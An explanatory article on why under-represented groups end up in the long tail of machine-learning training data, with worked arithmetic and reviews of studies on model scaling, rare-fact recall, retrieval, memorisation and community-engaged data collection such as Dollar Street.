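# Under-represented groups in machine learning data: the long tail, the limits of scaling, and collection with communities

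## What a long tail is and how groups end up in it

Under-represented groups in machine learning are groups of people who rarely appear in the data that models learn from. A model is a program that adjusts its internal numbers to fit a large set of examples, called training data, until it can predict the next word of a text or name the object in a photograph. Most of the training data for today's large models is web-scraped, which means that software copies text, images and sound from public web pages, usually without asking the people concerned. The web has much more material in English and about rich countries than in most other languages or about most other places. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a "long-tailed" distribution in which minority perspectives are "vastly outnumbered". A minority perspective here means the knowledge,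 language, self-description or opinions of a group that is heavily outnumbered in a dataset, whatever its share of the population.

Developers usually respond by scaling, which means enlarging the model, the dataset or the computation without changing how they choose data. Fewer projects have gone to the people in the tail and gathered data with them. Simple arithmetic partly determines what either approach can achieve.

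### Head and tail

In a long-tailed distribution, a few categories (the head) hold most of the examples, and very many categories (the tail) hold few each. Words are the best-known case. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" accounts for nearly 7% of all words and "of" for a little over 3.5%. Zipf's law states that the frequency of the k-th most common item is roughly proportional to 1/k. Real language follows the law only approximately, and *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* describes it as "near-Zipfian". The skew is still extreme, with 0.3% of distinct English words making up half of all the words in use.

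An invented corpus shows how this affects a group in the tail. Suppose it contains web pages in 100 languages, the largest language has a million pages, and the rest follow Zipf's law exactly. The corpus then has about 5.19 million pages. Now suppose the developers collect ten times as much from the same source.

| Language, by rank | Pages | Pages after tenfold collection | Share, before and after |
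|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 19.3% |
| 2nd | 500,000 | 5,000,000 | 9.6% |
| 10th | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.9% |
| 100th | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.19% |

The hundredth language gains 90,000 pages, which may well help a model to learn it. Its share does not move. The real web is more lopsided than this at the top. Common Crawl is a non-profit whose free archive of web pages supplies much of the text for language models, and in its July 2026 crawl English was the main language of 40.6% of pages, Turkish of 1.35% and Arabic of 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). (Those figures count pages, not words.)

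Share matters because of what training optimises. For text, a model's loss on a word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that word beforehand: close to zero if it expected the word, large if it did not. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, which for the invented corpus is

average loss = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + … + s₁₀₀L₁₀₀,

where s is a language's share of the data and L the model's mean loss on it. Halving the loss on the hundredth language, from 6 to 3, lowers the average by 0.0058. So does trimming the loss on the first language from 3.00 to 2.97. A developer who watches only the average cannot tell the two apart, and the trim is usually much easier to get.

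Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, measured the effect on words. The 2,500 most common words made up about three quarters of both the text and the total loss. Chung and Kim then enlarged the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of words and word fragments it works with, from 24,000 entries to 196,000. Average loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136, an improvement by the usual standard. But loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.18 to 13.40, which means that the typical probability the model gave to a rare word dropped from about 1 in 72,000 to about 1 in 660,000. Enlarging the model itself improved its performance mainly on common words, but did not raise its loss on rare ones.

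The tail as a whole can make up a large share of the data, even when each group in it makes up very little. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two situations. With only two categories in a ratio of 99 to 1, the rare one supplies 1% of the data, and a model can neglect it with little effect on its overall performance. With thousands of rare categories, the rare ones together can be most of the data. In the invented corpus, the ninety languages below the top ten hold 44% of the pages, yet none of them holds more than 1.8%.

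The same study shows that part of the tail's disadvantage comes from the training procedure, and that engineers can reduce it. In a simplified version of the problem, plain gradient descent leaves a fraction (1 − αs)ᵗ of the original error in a category after t steps, where α is the step size and s is the category's share. With α = 1 and the shares above, ten steps leave 12% of the error in the largest language and 98% in the smallest. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales its steps so that they do not shrink with the category's share. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small language model with each method, gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. Adam speeds up learning in the tail, but it still minimises an average in which each tail group has a tiny weight.

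### Facts, inputs and opinions

Facts about a group, the inputs its members produce, and the opinions they hold can all be rare in training data, and each calls for a different remedy. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on rare knowledge and sorts that knowledge by subject into linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal kinds. For the people concerned, it is more useful to separate facts, inputs and opinions.

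Rare facts are a familiar example of a long tail. Badhe and colleagues review work which found that language models rank the popularity of holidays accurately for the United States but much less accurately for sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia. They explain that the errors sound plausible because, when a fact is rare, a model can often lower its loss by predicting something generic, such as that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

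Inputs are what members of the group give to a system, such as their voices, photographs and way of writing. A model may contain all the relevant information and still fail on these inputs. Models often get reasoning problems wrong in African American Vernacular English that they solve reliably in standardised English. Speakers of Indian languages often type them in Latin letters, and the survey cites work in which models handled such messages worse than messages in the native script, even when they appeared to have interpreted the request correctly.

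A group's opinions can be scarce in training data even when facts and inputs are not. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb-2, a large multilingual training corpus, for pages from state media, a category that ranges from government mouthpieces to independent public broadcasters. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of the state media pages in these languages came from outlets the paper classes as state-controlled. A model can learn Uyghur grammar well from such pages, but they are weak evidence of what Uyghur speakers think.

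Minority opinions can also disappear from a model's answers even when it has learned the data perfectly. Suppose 90% of people answer A to a question and 10% answer B, and the training data have the same proportions. Training pushes the model to match those proportions, because its average loss is 0.325 if it gives B a probability of 10% and 0.470 if it gives B only 1%. A well-trained model will therefore give B a probability of 10%. But a chatbot has to produce one answer at a time, and if it always gives the most likely one, everyone who asks the question will get A.

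Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities would produce B about a hundred times in the thousand. Many systems do choose at random, but only after cutting off the unlikely options, a practice that Badhe and colleagues list among the ways in which models lose rare knowledge. One common method, nucleus sampling, keeps the likeliest options until their probabilities add up to a set threshold. With a threshold of 90%, A alone reaches it and B is gone. (Real systems apply the rule to each word or word fragment and not to whole answers, so the effect is less clean than this.)

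Ten times more data from the same population would only make the 90% estimate more precise. Upsampling means showing a model examples from a rare category more often than they naturally occur. If the model always gives the likeliest answer, upsampling B has no effect on its answers until B passes 50%, when the model switches from always answering A to always answering B. Giving the likeliest answer is right for a fact the model has learned, but when opinion is divided, it leaves out one side. The remedy has to address how the system answers as well as what it has learned.

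### How groups become rare

Much of the loss happens before anyone builds a dataset. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of bias. Historical bias is real inequality that even accurate records reproduce, such as the shortage of pictures of women presidents in many countries. Representational bias is a mismatch between the world and the part of it that exists in digital form, and it arises in more varied ways. Archives long concentrated on the papers of governments and social elites, and began to document other people's lives in earnest only with the social history of the 1960s. Officials have sometimes destroyed records on purpose. Other records are never made, as in the United Arab Emirates, where a stigma against women photographing their own faces makes such pictures disproportionately rare.

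For Africa, Hall and colleagues trace the gap to colonial rule, when Europeans kept the historical record and drew borders without regard to the societies they divided. Some of the damage is lost detail more than missing data. A dataset that labels an item "Kenya" or "Nigeria" may look inclusive while merging many distinct cultures into one.

A group's share of the data also depends on who publishes online and in what language. According to figures assembled in *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026), Bengali has about 242 million native speakers, some 3% of humanity, but accounts for less than 0.5% of web content, compared with about 49.5% for English. The paper attributes this less to internet access than to the economics of producing content and the long concentration of technology development in English-speaking places. Access probably still affects which Bengali speakers publish, since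 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh use the internet, compared with 71.4% in the cities. Tagalog shows the effect of language choice more clearly. It has roughly 80 million speakers but makes up 0.010% of Common Crawl, while Czech, with far fewer speakers, makes up 1.15%. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual models, attributes this to the Philippine internet being mostly in English.

Web crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, narrow the data further. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had "always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to suggest sites to crawl. Publishers can also refuse to be copied. Respecting their refusal is reasonable, but it gives publishers who allow copying a larger share of the data. Li and colleagues found that state-controlled outlets' share of state media pages in English web crawls rose from 39% in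 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures apply 2025 judgements of each outlet's independence to every year, but judgements from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. The researchers attribute the sharp rise after mid-2024 to publishers opting out of crawling. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from state-controlled outlets changed far less.

Finally, automatic rules or models called quality filters decide which scraped items stay in a training set. Some of these filters discard material from non-Western cultures and marginalised groups at higher rates than other material.

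Modest losses at each stage multiply. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population, and its material is half as likely as everyone else's to get through each of four stages: existing in digital form, going onto the public web, being reached by a crawler and passing the filter. The group's share of the finished dataset is then about 0.7%, even though nobody set out to exclude it.

Rarity in data is therefore a poor guide to rarity in the population. Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh (2024) note in *Position* that a "long tail" normally refers to uncommon events, but here it refers to samples that seldom appear in a model's training data, and the people behind them may be no less common than anyone else. An error that occurs only in Bengali would affect less than 0.5% of a test set drawn from the web, but about 3% of the world's people.

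Farnadi and colleagues also warn that having too few examples is only part of the problem. Data from marginalised groups often differ in kind from the majority's and vary a great deal within each group, so giving extra weight to the few available examples does not supply the missing variety. They support this argument with a simplified illustration, not an experiment. Still, it is hard to dispute for the invented hundredth language if most of its 10,000 pages come from one broadcaster.

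### Collecting data with the people concerned

In community-engaged collection, members of a group contribute examples and have some say over what the project collects or how others may use it. If speakers of the hundredth language contribute 10,000 new pages, they double its page count and almost double its share, from 0.19% to 0.38%. Scraping ten times as many pages would raise the count further, but it would take another 47 million pages and leave the share unchanged. Contributors can also supply material that was never on the web.

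Hall and colleagues divide such crowdsourcing into two forms. In top-down collection, organisers set the task and recruit contributors, typically through a company that hires and directs data workers. Bottom-up collection is open to any member of the community, relies largely on volunteers, and lets contributors help shape the task, for example by deciding what kinds of data to gather. Hall and colleagues class ORBIT, a dataset for recognising objects in blind people's videos, as top-down because it involved annotators employed by a company, but they also present it as an example of ethical recruitment. Their examples of bottom-up work are Masakhane, a network for African-language translation, and the multilingual Aya project.

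Top-down projects are easier to run at scale, but they leave out everyone who is not a data worker and usually fix in advance what counts as a valid contribution. Some of their safeguards also wrongly flag legitimate contributors. For example, a company may flag an account as fraudulent because several people seem to share it, which is ordinary in a household with one computer. Bottom-up projects avoid some of these problems but require a great deal of unpaid effort, and Hall and colleagues concede that most participatory projects in AI have not shifted much power from researchers to participants. The two approaches can also overlap, since a company can pay its contributors and still let them redesign the task.

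Community archives, which belong to the groups they document, are an earlier form of bottom-up collection. They have existed in the English-speaking world since the 1970s, and Jo and Gebru recommend them as a model for machine learning. One of their examples is Mukurtu, a system in which Indigenous communities upload their own material, describe it in their own vocabulary, mark what is sensitive and set the terms on which others may see or share it. Some archivists have objected that quality falls as more people contribute. Jo and Gebru take the objection seriously and answer that each project must work out how much expert supervision its subject needs.

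## Facts about rare topics: a test of 38 language models

Developers who respond to the long tail by scaling expect a larger model to learn the rare facts that a smaller one missed. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 38 language models for academic references. References suit this test because a model either recalls a real work or makes one up, and anyone can check which. A programme on AI for development in Africa supported the study. Several of the 24 topics tested, such as mobile banking, rural electrification and bed nets against malaria, matter most in poorer countries.

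### Ten references on each topic

Smith and colleagues asked every model to list ten scholarly works on a topic. The topics form six groups of four, each running from broad to narrow. In the education group, OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly literature, lists 5.9 million works on education, about 72,000 on girls' education, about 19,000 on school dropout and 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The researchers could not see the models' training data, so they used these counts as a stand-in for how much text on a topic each model was trained on.

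The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service, SourceVerify, searched scholarly indexes for each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the record it found. A matching field adds its weight to the score, a contradictory field subtracts it, and a missing field does not count. Suppose a model names a real paper with the right title (weight 0.25), authors (0.20) and journal (0.15), gets the year wrong (0.15) and gives no identifier. The score is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. Another language model then rated the work as relevant (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0) to the topic. The product of the two scores is the reference's quality, from 0 to 1.

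Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four researchers checked its accuracy and left out his ratings. Human reviewers rated 288 references, and the service agreed with 94.4% of their ratings. It never passed a fabricated reference as real, and its only errors were failures to confirm 17 real works, each of which the model had cited with some mistake. If such misses are more common for obscure works, the scores on rare topics are a little too low.

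The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 0.08. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B, with eight billion parameters, cited an author called Smith on all 24 topics. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged 0.85. In 37 of the 38 models, quality tended to rise with the size of the literature.

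Smith and colleagues then fitted a formula to 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word. These came from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If P were the full count, even the one-billion-parameter model would score almost 1 on every topic.

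For a 405-billion-parameter model and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the size term is 1.48 × 2.61 = 3.86 and the topic term is 0.46 × 6.08 = 2.80. Their sum minus 5.19 is 1.47, so the predicted quality is σ(1.47) = 0.81. For the same model and rural school dropout, which has 32 works, the topic term falls to 0.69, the total to −0.64 and the predicted quality to 0.35.

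### Signal and noise

The shape of the formula comes from an idea about how models store facts. A model represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of the others, and this interference is the noise. The signal is how strongly training stored the concept, and it grows with the number of times the concept appeared.

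Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.005 for 40,000. A concept stored at a strength of 0.007 would be lost in the smaller space but recoverable in the larger one. In this account, a bigger model reduces the noise for every concept, while more text about a topic strengthens the signal only for that topic.

Smith and colleagues present this account as motivation for the formula, not as proof. It makes three assumptions about how signal, capacity and frequency scale, which their data cannot test separately. Other mechanisms could produce the same S-shaped curve. The measured relationship between size, literature and recall does not depend on whether the account is right.

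### What a larger model gains in the tail

The formula allows a direct comparison between a common topic and a rare one as models grow. The last row below is hypothetical.

| Parameters | Predicted quality, climate change (1.2 million works) | Predicted quality, rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |
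| 16 trillion | 0.98 | 0.85 |

As models grow, scores at first rise faster on the common topic, and the gap between the two topics roughly doubles between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Beyond 405 billion, the common topic has little left to gain and the rare one catches up, so scaling does improve scores on rare topics. A tenfold larger model adds 1.48 to the sum inside the formula, whereas a tenfold larger literature adds only 0.46. A topic with a tenth of the literature therefore needs a model about twice as large to reach the same score.

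Larger models had also learned less famous papers. Among correct references, the median number of citations was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

According to the formula, though, a model needs about 1.1 trillion parameters to score 0.5 on the topic with 32 works, and thirty times as many to score 0.9. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the lower score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters.

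The published coefficients give a lower answer, about 33 trillion parameters. Rounding explains little of the difference, since any values that round to the published ones give between 32 and 35 trillion. The estimate is very sensitive to the fit. If the coefficient on size were one standard error lower, at 1.39 instead of 1.48, the answer would be over 65 trillion. All these figures lie far outside the data, because the largest model in the fit has 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro was not in the fit. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, and such models did worse than the formula predicts for their total size.

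The contrast between 0.90 and 0.43 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each score comes from at most ten references. Across all 24 topics, the quality of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model tested, had almost no rank correlation with the size of the literature (0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match). Smith and colleagues attribute this to its high scores on nearly every topic. For this model, a rare topic usually no longer meant a low score, although it still did badly on the rarest one.

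Model size and the amount of literature on a topic together explain 60% of the variation in the scores. Much of the rest must come from how developers choose data and train their models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have the same number of parameters, for example, but Llama averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 averaged 0.05. Every topic and reference was in English, so the formula may not hold for the languages rarest in training data. It may not hold for other kinds of fact either.

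The number of works is also an awkward measure because it affects both how hard the task is and how much relevant text the model was trained on. A model can succeed on climate change by naming any ten of 1.2 million works, whereas ten works directly about rural school dropout would be almost a third of all those OpenAlex lists. This difference in difficulty probably accounts for some of the penalty for rare topics.

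With those cautions, the formula gives a rough estimate of how much writing more about a topic would help, as an alternative to scaling. Raising a literature from 32 works to 320 would lift a 405-billion-parameter model's predicted quality from 0.35 to 0.46, about as much as doubling the model's size. Writing 288 papers is a great deal of work, but it costs much less than adding another 400 billion parameters. The effect is uncertain because the study compared existing topics and did not test the effect of adding text.

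### Evidence that the documents matter

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did change the training text. They also studied models with public training data, which let them count the documents relevant to a question. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with 10,000. The counts are rough, because only about 60% of a sample of 300 documents had any information relevant to the question.

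To test whether rare questions are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered the same kind of question with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the rare ones. The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with only a few, because the original model could not answer those either. The experiment shows that removing documents removes knowledge, and suggests that a model of that size learned almost nothing from a handful of documents.

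Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger text collections would help much, because fivefold increases usually brought small gains and five datasets assembled by different teams covered the same facts in nearly the same proportions. They were also more pessimistic about larger models than Smith and colleagues were. They extended the trend for BLOOM and calculated that a model would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on rare questions, although the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵. Even the lower figure is twenty times the 50 trillion that Smith and colleagues estimated for a different task. The two studies agree that larger models do better and that the final gains require a very large increase in size, but neither gives a dependable estimate of how large.

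### Why rare examples have to be memorised

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical explanation for why the tail takes up so much capacity. It argues that memorising single examples is unavoidable with long-tailed data, although learning usually means finding a pattern that many examples share, and textbooks treat such memorisation as a fault. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the model gets it right after training on it but would probably get it wrong if it had been left out of the training data.

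Suppose a dataset of n photographs includes one picture of an unusual kind of bird. The picture may be an outlier that will never recur, in which case memorising it is useless, or it may belong to a kind that makes up about one in n of all birds, in which case memorising it will help with every later picture of that kind. One picture is not enough to distinguish these cases. In a long-tailed distribution, so many kinds have a frequency near 1/n that ignoring them all would lower accuracy substantially, so the best policy is to memorise every example that appears only once, including the outliers.

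Feldman quantifies this for 50,000 training examples and 50,000 categories whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one in their category. Each of these that the model fails to learn adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of training examples. With ten possible labels, a model that learns none of these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which is about 15%.

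Any method that limits memorisation does most harm to small subgroups, because the model can learn about larger groups from other examples. Two such methods are compression, which lets a model run on cheaper hardware, and differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can tell whether a given person's data were included. In one experiment that Feldman cites, differential privacy reduced accuracy at reading photographed house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Small groups whose members have good reason to want privacy may therefore lose the most accuracy when a model is trained this way.

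The theorem concerns a simplified kind of classification, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising has a further benefit, because a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle cases it has never seen.

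### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

If rare facts have to be stored one by one, the number of them a model knows should indicate its size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found in controlled experiments that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model can't work out an institution's founding year by reasoning, and storing it takes about 9 bits if it could be any of 500 years.

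In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) used this to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. His 1,400 questions, grouped into seven levels of obscurity, ask for facts such as when a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Across 93 models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion.

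The wide range is justified because the estimate has already changed substantially. The first version of the paper estimated 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, said that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and revised the scoring.

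One of Li's findings held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made, and it matters more for the tail than the size of GPT-5.5 does. Between 2023 and 2026, models of a given size became much better at reasoning but no better at recalling obscure facts. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Their scores on Li's questions rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who can afford only a small model have therefore gained better reasoning but no better recall of facts about rare subjects.

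Li also found that a subject's fame only partly predicted which facts the models got right. A well-known bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened, so models often recognised the name but could not give the date. Accuracy seemed to depend on how often text states the particular fact and clearly links it to the right name. This put some people at a disadvantage regardless of their achievements. Among computer scientists with similar numbers of citations, models recognised those with common East Asian surnames 22.6% of the time and those with unusual names 44.6% of the time. Li had no direct measure of how often each name appeared in training data, so other differences between the two groups may contribute.

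Larger models also remember common material better. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimated models' size from how well they continue sentences from *Alice in Wonderland* and other texts that almost every training set contains. The method accounted for 95% of the variation in size among 19 dense models.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

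A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage that leads up to the fact and letting it finish the sentence. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking ordinary questions in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that venue.

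The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. The gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 points in recall. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

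This seriously challenges the view that the tail needs ever larger models, because extra reasoning costs far less than extra parameters. But facts in Wikipedia are already better documented than most of the tail. On Li's questions, reasoning helped most with moderately obscure facts and made no difference with the rarest, where even the leading models answered only 22–28% correctly. In the study by Smith and colleagues, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 produced worse references with reasoning switched on. Reasoning seems to help when the model has stored the fact, which is often not the case for the rarest facts.

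### Looking facts up

The main alternative to storing rare facts in the model is retrieval. The system uses the user's question to search a collection of documents, picks a few passages and places them before the question, and the model answers with the text in view. Retrieval also reduces a common kind of error. According to *RPDR* (2026), a study of retrieval for rare questions, models that rely on memory tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones.

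Kandpal and colleagues tested retrieval in two ways. When they gave models the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy rose dramatically, and the models did better on rare questions than on common ones, as people had. When an ordinary keyword search chose the paragraphs, models still did better than they had from memory at every level of rarity. The gains were largest on rare questions, even though the search was slightly worse at finding passages about rare facts. For the 32 papers on rural school dropout, retrieval looks much more promising than a model with tens of trillions of parameters.

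*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Apple that combines storage with retrieval. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion training documents into nested clusters by subject and gave each cluster its own small block of parameters. For each question, the system fetches only the blocks that match the subject and adds them to a small general model. Only similar documents change a block during training, so common material is less likely to overwrite the rare facts in it. On the atomic numbers of the chemical elements that appear least often in the training data, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was 17% accurate without the extra blocks and 83% accurate with them. Even the rarest element has a well-documented atomic number, though, so this is a fairly easy kind of rare fact.

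All these remedies need an existing document. Retrieval fails if nobody wrote the fact down, if the text is missing from the collection the system searches, or if outsiders wrote the only account and got it wrong. Badhe and colleagues' definition of the long tail includes practical knowledge that people use without recording it, such as how a clinic reaches a diagnosis or how a craft is done. A search for such knowledge returns nothing or a passage about somebody else's practice, which the model may present as the answer. Looking up facts also does little for a speech recogniser that was not trained on the speaker's accent. In these cases someone has to record the missing material before a model can learn it or look it up.

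## A hundred billion web images: what more data changed

Developers can scale the data as well as the model. The most direct tests of this come from systems that match images with text, such as CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP converts a photograph and a caption each into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar if the photograph and caption appeared together on the web, and less similar if they did not. To name an object, the system compares a photograph with captions such as "a photo of a stove" and picks the closest match. This is a zero-shot test because the model gets no labelled examples first.

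### Equal steps from tenfold increases

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how accuracy on a concept depends on the number of training examples. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts from standard tests appeared in five training datasets, the largest of which has 400 million image-text pairs. A pair counted only if the concept appeared in both the image and the caption. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models.

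Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the count. This is log-linear growth:

accuracy = a + b log₁₀ n,

where n is the number of examples and a and b are constants. Suppose a model names a concept correctly 20% of the time after 100 examples, and b is 10 percentage points. The model reaches 30% after 1,000 examples, 40% after 10,000 and 60% after a million. The first gain of 10 points takes 900 new examples, and the fourth takes 900,000.

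If the developers collect ten times as much data from the same source, every concept gains 10 points. A concept with 100 examples goes from 20% to 30%, one with a million goes from 60% to 70%, and the gap between them stays at 40 points. The gap starts to close only when the common concept has little room left to improve.

The relationship held when the training data excluded the 50 million images most similar to the test images, and for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. But the study compared common concepts with rare ones, which may be harder for other reasons. It did not enlarge a dataset while keeping everything else the same.

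More than two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared relative to the size of the datasets, and concepts that were rare in one dataset tended to be rare in the others. Udandarao and colleagues therefore built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Forty models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard object-naming test. Among the larger models, however, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for better models.

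### One hundred billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind later enlarged a dataset under controlled conditions in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times as many as in the largest dataset previously reported. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. They then drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from this collection.

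They then trained small, medium and large versions of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, on each of the three datasets. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, which took 100 passes through the smallest dataset, ten through the middle one or one through the largest. For models of the same size, the computation was therefore equal and only the variety of examples differed. Random sampling also kept each group's share of the data the same, as in the invented corpus of 100 languages.

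Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs barely changed results on 15 Western-centred benchmarks. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.9, meaning that differences at least this large would occur by chance 90% of the time if the extra data had no effect. Results on six tests of cultural diversity improved, with a p-value of 0.002. In one of these tests, the model receives ten labelled household photographs per country from the Dollar Street collection and must then identify the country where other photographs were taken. The medium model's accuracy rose from 35.9% after training on 10 billion pairs to 41.7% after training on 100 billion.

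This is the strongest evidence that scaling can help the tail. Nobody chose the additional 90 billion pairs with under-represented places in mind, yet the models learned more about those places. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to cultural concepts so rare that a model can learn them only from a very large collection.

Accuracy did not improve equally on all six tests. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs.

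| Test | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the country, Dollar Street | +3.7 | +5.8 | +5.4 |
| Guess the country, GeoDE | +0.1 | +4.5 | +2.7 |
| Guess the region, GeoDE | +1.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 |
| Name the object, Dollar Street | +0.3 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| Name the object, GeoDE | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Name the landmark, GLDv2 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Average of 15 Western benchmarks | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.1 |

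The models improved most at identifying where a photograph came from. They improved much less at naming what it showed, and the medium model became slightly worse at naming objects in Dollar Street. A person who points a phone at a stove usually wants the system to recognise the stove, not the country. Still, a model that can tell Indonesian kitchens from Nigerian ones has learned something about both, which might help with other tasks.

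Wang and colleagues looked for such a benefit by using their medium models as the visual part of PaliGemma, which answers questions about images and writes captions. They found no consistent improvement. With the visual part fixed, the average score was 75.1 for the model trained on 1 billion pairs, 73.7 for 10 billion and 75.3 for 100 billion.

The cultural tests may have shown larger gains than the Western benchmarks partly because they left more room for improvement. Wang and colleagues checked this on a multilingual benchmark and found only a weak link between low starting scores and large gains. Individual results are also noisy. In the earlier tenfold increase, from 1 billion to 10 billion pairs, the medium model's accuracy at guessing the country in Dollar Street images fell from 36.4% to 35.9%. Google has not released the dataset, so outside researchers would have to build their own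 to repeat the experiment.

### How photographers gathered the test images

Much of this evidence depends on Dollar Street and GeoDE, two collections for which people took new photographs. Gapminder, a Swedish non-profit, created Dollar Street by sending photographers into more than 400 homes in 63 countries to photograph nearly 300 kinds of household object, according to IEEE Spectrum. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues (2022) prepared 38,479 of these photographs for machine learning, labelled with the object, the country and the household's monthly income. Some of the homes have no internet access, and the lowest income is $26.99 a month. Few pictures of such homes would reach the web without a project like this.

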